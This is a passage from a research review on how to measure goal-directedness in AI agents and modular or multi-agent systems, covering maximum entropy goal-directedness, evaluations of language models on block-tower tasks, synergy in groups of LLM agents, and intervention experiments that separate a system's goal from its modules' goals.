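Here A is the average probability that the agent models gave to the observed moves, and D is the same average for the device models.

They tested this on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons. The agent models head for a balloon by the shortest route, with some errors. The device models react only to what is directly ahead and to their own last move. That makes 24 possible situations and over 10¹⁴ different devices without randomness. The table shows how badly each kind of explanation predicted each path, measured by the negative logarithm of its probability, so lower numbers are better:

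| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, makes the agent explanation nearly a thousand times as likely as the device explanation. The indirect route in the third row still counts as agent-like because few simple rules would lead to that balloon at all.

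The path with two destinations is the most relevant to modular systems. It looks like a device's path if agents must keep one goal. Allowing agents to change goals makes it look like an agent's, but each change makes the agent explanation less probable, so this helps only if changes are rare. A rabbit whose modules take turns at every step would move back and forth beside the wolf, and would probably be classified as a device because the rule "do the opposite of the last move" predicts its path perfectly.

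The result depends on which explanations the observer includes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. If the devices include every computer program, some of them will plan towards goals, so the device explanation can only be worse than the goal explanation by a limited amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs, and they accept that the answer is relative to the observer.

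### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction of what a system with that utility would do, without assuming that the system is good at pursuing it. For each level of average utility that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

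MEG = max E[Σ (log p(d | s) − log(1/n))]

Here p is one of the maximum entropy policies, d is the system's decision in situation s, and n is the number of options it had. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The maximum entropy policies choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures how strongly the policy favours better moves. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8:

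exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

so β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

When decisions follow one another, a softened Q-value takes the place of the utility:

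Q(s, a) = E[U + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))]

The sum runs over the next actions a′. As β grows, the second term approaches the maximum of Q(s′, a′), which is what Q-learning uses. To find the best β, the algorithm compares the real system's average utility with the predicted policy's. It raises β if the real system's average is higher and lowers β if it is lower. Prediction accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search doesn't get stuck at a lower one.

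MEG correctly gives a constant reward a score of zero. If all outcomes have the same utility, the most random policy is to choose uniformly, which predicts behaviour no better than guessing. The score is also zero for anything the system can't affect. Doubling a utility function halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, but rescaling only one module's part of a summed reward can change the score. Oddly, a mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if the difference matters.

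### When the goal is unknown

If the system's goal is unknown, an observer can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. The observer chooses variables that the goal might concern, such as the position of the cheese, and uses a neural network to search for the utility function over those variables that best predicts the behaviour. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

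A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues limits what such a search can reveal. If a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the intermediate outcome scores at least as high as the final one. In the actor-critic example, the rabbit's action affects the reward only through whether it finds food. The pair therefore scores at least as high for food as for the reward, even though food is only a means to the reward. The theorem is also useful in practice, because evidence that a system is pursuing an outcome next week must also appear in how it affects what happens tomorrow.

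MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the score in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff, and the goal is in the top right corner. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
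| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. The highest-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. With one goal square, the search's best candidate scored lower than the actual reward, so the search can miss good candidates.

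In another test, the agent moved at random for part of the time. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the highest score found by the search fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Even at 10%, some other utility function scored more than ten times as high as the actual reward. One likely reason is that maximum entropy policies make a mistake less often when it loses more reward, while this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

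MacDermott and colleagues state several limits of the score. Calculating it requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation for large systems. The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model by the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the situations the system normally encounters, so two policies that differ in a single early decision can end up in different situations and get very different scores.

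### Scoring several modules together

MEG can cover a set of decisions, so it can score the joint policy of several modules. If the modules share control, there is one decision per step, and the score depends only on what the arbitrator does. If each module controls its own actions, the score adds up the evidence from all the modules, with a single β for the whole group.

Adding up evidence can make unrelated parts seem to share a goal. Suppose two mice in separate mazes each go towards their own cheese 80% of the time. Their joint score for total cheese is about 0.39, twice the score of either mouse, although neither mouse affects or knows about the other. The shared β can also hide a goal. If the second mouse moves at random, the best prediction with a shared β is that each mouse goes towards its cheese 65% of the time. The joint score for total cheese drops to about 0.09, while the score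 for the first mouse's cheese alone is still 0.19.

A high score also doesn't show where in the system the goal is. Sarsa modules that meet the conditions for adding up learn the same policy as a single learner with the summed reward, and a table could list the same move for each situation. MEG uses only the system's behaviour, so all three must get the same score. The actor-critic rabbit scores 0.69 for the reward because it always goes out. Freezing the critic's predictions wouldn't change this score, even though the actor and critic could then no longer adapt.

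Scoring one module at a time doesn't solve this problem, because the observer still has to decide what counts as that module's action. FindFood might look strongly directed towards food if the observer scores the moves it recommends, but only weakly if the observer scores the moves the rabbit makes. Abel and colleagues describe a similar choice in a single neural network, where one can draw the agent's boundary around all the layers or only the last few. Even the optimal policy can depend on that boundary.

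Rajcic and Søgaard add that the causal diagrams behind MEG treat everything outside the agent as an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other's best move depends on whether it recognises the bluff. Game theory methods can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

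### Testing language models

Some researchers have looked for goals inside a system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier to tell policies optimised for random rewards from policies chosen at random. They then trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to predict either every word fragment in a text or only one or ten of them, as a stand-in for frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could partly distinguish these versions by their internal activity. This shows that the type of training leaves traces, but those traces may not be goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They argue that too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Because they tested weights rather than activity, their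 result doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera's.

Most behavioural measures have trouble separating a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by testing a model on the parts of a task first. They use the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully, then calculate

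goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (simulated − random)

where each term is an average result. For example, if random choices produce a tower of 15 cm, the model builds one of 17 cm and the simulation predicts 19 cm, the score is 0.5.

The tasks involved three to five blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Its height measurements had random errors of about 10%, but it could repeat them any number of times. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant text interrupted it. The last task combined all these difficulties.

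Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from early 2025 or before. Most didn't use their abilities fully. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably repeat its measurements, but went ahead after measuring each block once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general property of each model. Encouraging prompts made the models more goal-directed, but not fully.

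These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing a different goal well. A low score for a modular system is also ambiguous. If a pipeline does worse than tests of its components predict, one component may be pursuing a different goal, or the components may be giving each other unsuitable inputs.

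Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square, and also examined the model's internals. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, as expected if it was pursuing the goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are useful. "Reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of the model's behaviour but not its pattern of mistakes.

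The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a faulty map, although an inaccurate reconstruction could also make some wrong moves look right by accident. The evidence that the model used this map is weak, because replacing the relevant activity changed its choices only when it was replaced in every layer at once.

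### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG, like similar measures, shows only how well a model fits a system. MEG gives a score of zero to a mouse in a maze without cheese, but they note that zero is the highest possible score there, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They also argue that a goal need not be fully represented inside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be searching for cheese, as an observer would describe it, without representing cheese at all.

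Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals count as meaningful and what counts as adapting. Under some of these choices, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

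The best reply is that an observer who chooses the frame can still make false predictions, just as someone who has chosen a reference frame can still be wrong about how fast a car is going. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances may separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict its behaviour only in familiar conditions. If someone opens a window, the broken thermostat does nothing to bring the room back to 20 degrees, so its supposed goal fails this test.

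The hypothesis that the rabbit trades off food and safety at a fixed weight can fail in the same way. Its move east was compatible with any weight on AvoidWolf between 0.3 and 2. An experimenter could narrow this range by arranging the food and the wolf so that the rabbit has only two moves. FindFood values the first at 0.8 and AvoidWolf values it at −0.6, while both value the second at 0.1. The rabbit should take the first move if the weight is below 1 and the second if it is above 1. If it takes the first, the weight must be between 0.3 and 1. If its choice in a third arrangement then required a weight above 2, no fixed weight would fit all three choices, and the experimenter would have to reject the hypothesis.

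The result still depends on which variables the observer considers and which changes the experimenter tries, and tests can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour in all of them. For example, an experimenter has to swap the cheese to learn whether a mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese, and there are always further distinctions to test. Arghal and colleagues report that experiments can identify a goal in principle if the system behaves optimally, observes everything and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. A system may also fail a test for a goal it does pursue because it is wrong about the world.

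The two sides are closer than they first appear. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings, and the reply requires a goal only to be a description that keeps predicting correctly. Such a description can correctly predict what the whole rabbit does without showing whether FindFood, AvoidWolf or the arbitrator is responsible. An experimenter can find that out only by changing the parts separately.

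## Which tests separate a goal of the whole from the goals of its parts?

Before changing any parts, one can check whether they behave as more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) did this by testing whether language-model agents in a group jointly carry information about the group's future that no single agent carries.

### A guessing game for ten agents

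The groups played a game taken from research on people. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing.

Suppose the target is 87. If all ten agents search the same way, they will all guess 8 for a total of 80, then all guess 9 for a total of 90, and keep alternating. They can win only if they guess different numbers, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8.

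Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt gave the rules and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The *theory-of-mind* prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

### Measuring what the agents know jointly

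*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information is *synergistic* if several sources provide it only in combination. Suppose a hallway light is on when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it, so they provide one bit of synergistic information.

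Riedl's first test measures how much synergistic information each pair of agents' current guesses gives about the same pair's next guesses. The second test uses the group's error, V, which is the total minus the target:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information and Xₖ is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive S means the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. A negative S is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent whose guess contains it. In the group that alternates between ten 8s and ten 9s, the current error gives one bit of information by predicting whether the next total will be too high or too low. But each agent's guess predicts this equally well, so S is 1 − 10 = −9.

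A third test measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error.

Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removed any stable roles. Another rearranged blocks of rounds, which disrupted the timing. Riedl also corrected for trends over time and, in a separate check, for the behaviour of simulated agents that searched mechanically without coordinating.

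The p-values in the table are the probabilities of getting results at least this strong if there were no real effect:

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error test (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents' information about the next error (p) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Synergy between pairs was least common with the theory-of-mind prompt, but the agents' guesses carried clear information about where the group was heading only with that prompt. Agents with personas differed from each other more consistently, and those with the theory-of-mind prompt did so most of all, but the three prompts led to similar success rates. Neither synergy nor *redundancy* (information that several agents share) alone predicted success, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl concludes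 that a group needs members who complement each other and are aligned on the same objective.

The evidence for synergy is weaker than it looks from the smallest p-values. In the group error test, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the 5% significance level, fewer than expected by chance. The results also depend on the choice of control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for time trends, synergy between pairs was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for the theory of mind prompt. With the correction based on simulated agents, which Riedl considers the stricter test, it was significant only for the theory of mind prompt.

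Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three won between 51% and 75% of their games, depending on the prompt, but Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14%. At least 80% of the Llama 8B groups still had agents with significantly different habits, so distinct roles were not enough to win. Qwen3, a reasoning model, often got stuck when 8 was too low and 9 was too high. It kept rereading the instructions because it didn't account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

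### Why joint structure is not yet a goal

The hallway light has as much synergy as two switches can provide, but it has no goal. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property that also occurs in very simple systems.

These measures also ignore direction. Mutual information depends on how predictable the group's error is, not on whether it shrinks, so a group that reliably moved away from its target could get the same score as one that moved towards it. A group can also have a goal without any synergy. If ten identical robots push a cart towards a door, each robot's movements give the same information about where the cart is going.

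In Riedl's game, every prompt asks the agents to help the group reach the mystery number. The experiment can therefore show how well they coordinate on that goal, but it can't show that the group acquired a goal its members lacked.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend synergy as a general criterion for emergence but acknowledge similar limits. They warn that synergy in observed data may differ from what an intervention would reveal, and that complex joint behaviour doesn't require an equally complex mechanism. Their ladder of evidence starts with detecting synergy, followed by locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and predicting new results. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so we can conclude that they caused the differences in coordination. But to find out what a system is pursuing, an experimenter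 has to create situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour.

### Four interventions

The table gives the predicted results of four kinds of intervention if the system has one goal, if one module dominates it, and if no single goal fits. An experimenter first has to specify the proposed system goal, including how it depends on the modules' rewards.

| Intervention | One system goal | A dominant module | No single goal |
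|---|---|---|---|
| Change one module's reward | Behaviour changes only as far as the goal depends on that reward | Behaviour changes a lot only if the module is the dominant one | Behaviour follows the rule for combining modules, and no stable goal predicts it |
| Replace a module with an equally able one | The system returns to the same goal, perhaps after relearning | The system returns to serving the dominant module's reward | The system may settle into a different pattern |
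| Block the usual route | Other modules compensate, even at a cost to their own rewards | Other modules compensate if the dominant module would lose out | Each module continues with its own job |
| Separate local and global aims | The system serves the global aim | The system serves the dominant module's aim | The choice depends on details such as which module acts first |

Dulberg and colleagues came close to testing the effect of changing a reward when they held one of their agent's bodily variables at a fixed level, which reduced that module's reward to zero. The modular agent still kept the other variables steady, which is evidence that this module had not been dominating it. But the result doesn't distinguish an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards from a looser collection of needs, because either could keep the remaining variables steady. A more informative experiment would double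 each module's reward in turn, calculate how an agent that maximises the new sum would divide its time, and compare the modular agent's behaviour with that.

In another example, Simpkins and Isbell increased AvoidWolf's rewards tenfold. This changed the behavior of the additive system but not of the system with a separately rewarded arbitrator, as one would expect if the second system's goal came from its arbitrator.

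**Replacing a module** is an easy test to misread because modules can share a goal and still depend on each other's habits. Suppose two pairs of robots have each learned to divide sites A and B between them. If an experimenter puts the two robots that go to A together, both will go to A, and the total will fall from 14 to 10. Both robots may still have rewards that favour a higher total, but one of them has to learn to go to B.

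Experiments that mix members from separately trained teams have had mixed results. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), teams that trained together generally earned more reward than teams assembled from separate training runs of the same algorithm. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers did about as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024), a group of five agents in a simulated power grid coped well when similarly trained outsiders replaced one or two members, but did much worse when they replaced three. A single untrained replacement did even more harm than three trained ones, so an experimenter has to match the replacement's ability to the original member's before drawing conclusions about goals.

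A system's recovery after a part is swapped may be more informative than the initial drop in performance. *TeamTR* (2026) replaced the smallest member of a team of three language models with a larger model, and the team's performance on a mathematics test immediately fell by 18%. Training the new member on 500 sample contexts beforehand largely prevented this drop. Without that preparation, the team gradually recovered during further training, so the recovery may reflect what the training rewarded rather than a goal that the other two members already had.

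One could test for a system-level goal by replacing the rabbit's FindFood module with a copy that learned from the same reward in a different training run, then letting the whole rabbit relearn. If the rabbit returned to the same balance of food and safety, that would be evidence of such a goal. In Humphrys's three-module example, however, the winner depended on which module happened to be in control first, so retraining could produce a different winner with the same rewards.

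**Blocking the usual route.** *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents in which one model, DeepSeek R1, repeatedly failed. The paper reports 166 occasions, in nine of twelve series of runs, on which other agents responded to R1's absence. There were none in the series where no agent failed, where the agents had no group context, or where their prompts didn't make them aware of their peers. The responses may reflect a group protecting a common goal, though many were slight. In the baseline series, agents responded 13 times across 21 runs. They merely noted the absence in eight cases, took over a task in two and redistributed the work in three.

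The agents in *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions using public data, didn't compensate when one of them was removed. When the researchers removed the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it, the system failed completely in 243 to 280 cases. Removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report usually made the answers worse, but the system still produced them. Each agent had a specialised job, so the others may have been unable to fill in even if doing so would have served their goals.

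Compensation can also come from purely local rewards. If the robot at site A breaks down, the robot at B can increase its own reward from 4 to 10 by moving to A. This restores most of the lost total, but the robot's own reward is enough to explain the move. In a better test, compensating would reduce the module's own reward. For example, an experimenter could reward the second robot only for visits to B, let it learn, and then disable the first. If the second robot still went to A, its own reward would not explain the move.

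The most direct test gives the system goals that it can't all satisfy. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with tasks whose safety and business goals conflict. In the news task, the business goal was 5 million views, and the safety goal allowed at most 5% misinformation. The 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation, so every program had to miss at least one goal.

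A single result in such a task can have several explanations. In the sepsis task, a second test could help distinguish teams trying to save money from careless ones by raising the cost of treatment from $4,000 to $8,000 and using new teams. Teams trying to save money should treat fewer patients at the higher price, while careless teams should treat about the same number at both prices. Teams that put safety first should treat nearly everyone with sepsis at either price. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run this comparison.

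*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that looks more like dominance. One agent in a team checks the others' answers, and it puts so much weight on accepting only answers beyond doubt that it hinders the task. One could test whether the checker dominates by giving the team questions where the evidence strongly favours an answer without proving it. If the team finishes when the checker's standard is relaxed, but similar changes to the other agents' instructions have little effect, the checker's aim probably dominates.

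### A worked test

Laroche and colleagues illustrated attractors with a two-goal system that is simple enough to allow exact predictions. When both goals are worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the system never moves, because its modules' values add up to 1.8 for staying and only 1 for going to either goal.

Someone watching it might conclude that it wants to stay. To test this, the experimenter lowers the reward for goal 2 to 0.1 and lets the modules relearn. Staying is now worth

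0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99

and going to goal 1 is still worth 1, so the system leaves and goes to goal 1. The possible explanations predict:

| Explanation | Goal 2 worth 1 | Goal 2 worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system maximises total reward | Goes to either goal | Goes to goal 1 |
| The system's goal is to stay | Stays | Stays |
| Module 1 dominates | Goes to goal 1 | Goes to goal 1 |
| Module 2 dominates | Goes to goal 2 | Goes to goal 2 |
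| The system adds up its Q-learning modules' values | Stays | Goes to goal 1 |

Only the last explanation fits both results. A maximiser of total reward would have left both times, and a system whose goal was to stay would have stayed both times. The second result alone would have been misleading, because a maximiser of total reward would also have gone to goal 1.

A system that never leaves its starting state can't learn that goal 2 is now worth less, so the experimenter has to make it explore while the modules relearn. The difference between 0.99 and 1 is also so small that a slight error in the learned values could reverse the choice. Lowering the reward to 0.05 would be safer, because staying would then be worth only 0.945.

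### Fixing the predictions in advance

After seeing both results, someone could still invent a system-level goal that fits them. For example, the goal might be to have two good options, so the system stays whenever goals 1 and 2 are both worth at least 0.5 and otherwise goes to the better one. This correctly predicts that the system stays in the first case and goes to goal 1 in the second.

A third experiment can separate this invented goal from the module-based explanation. If goal 2 is worth 0.3, the invented goal predicts that the system will go to goal 1, because only one of the options is good. The module-based explanation predicts that it will stay, because the modules' values make staying worth 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The result is useful only if both sides commit to their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, the defender of the invented goal can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and match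 all three results.

Riedl and Rosas similarly recommend that researchers making claims about synergy choose the parts, the target and the timescale for theoretical reasons, report at least one alternative to each choice, and state what their claim doesn't show. Anyone testing for a system-level goal could do the same and also write down which results would make them abandon the claim that one exists.

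Jørgensen and colleagues partly did this in their voting simulation by testing their model on changes they had not used to fit it. But those changes were of the same kind and from the same range as the ones in the training data. A harder test would be to fix one country's pollution by treaty and use the same model, without refitting it, to predict how the other four would respond.
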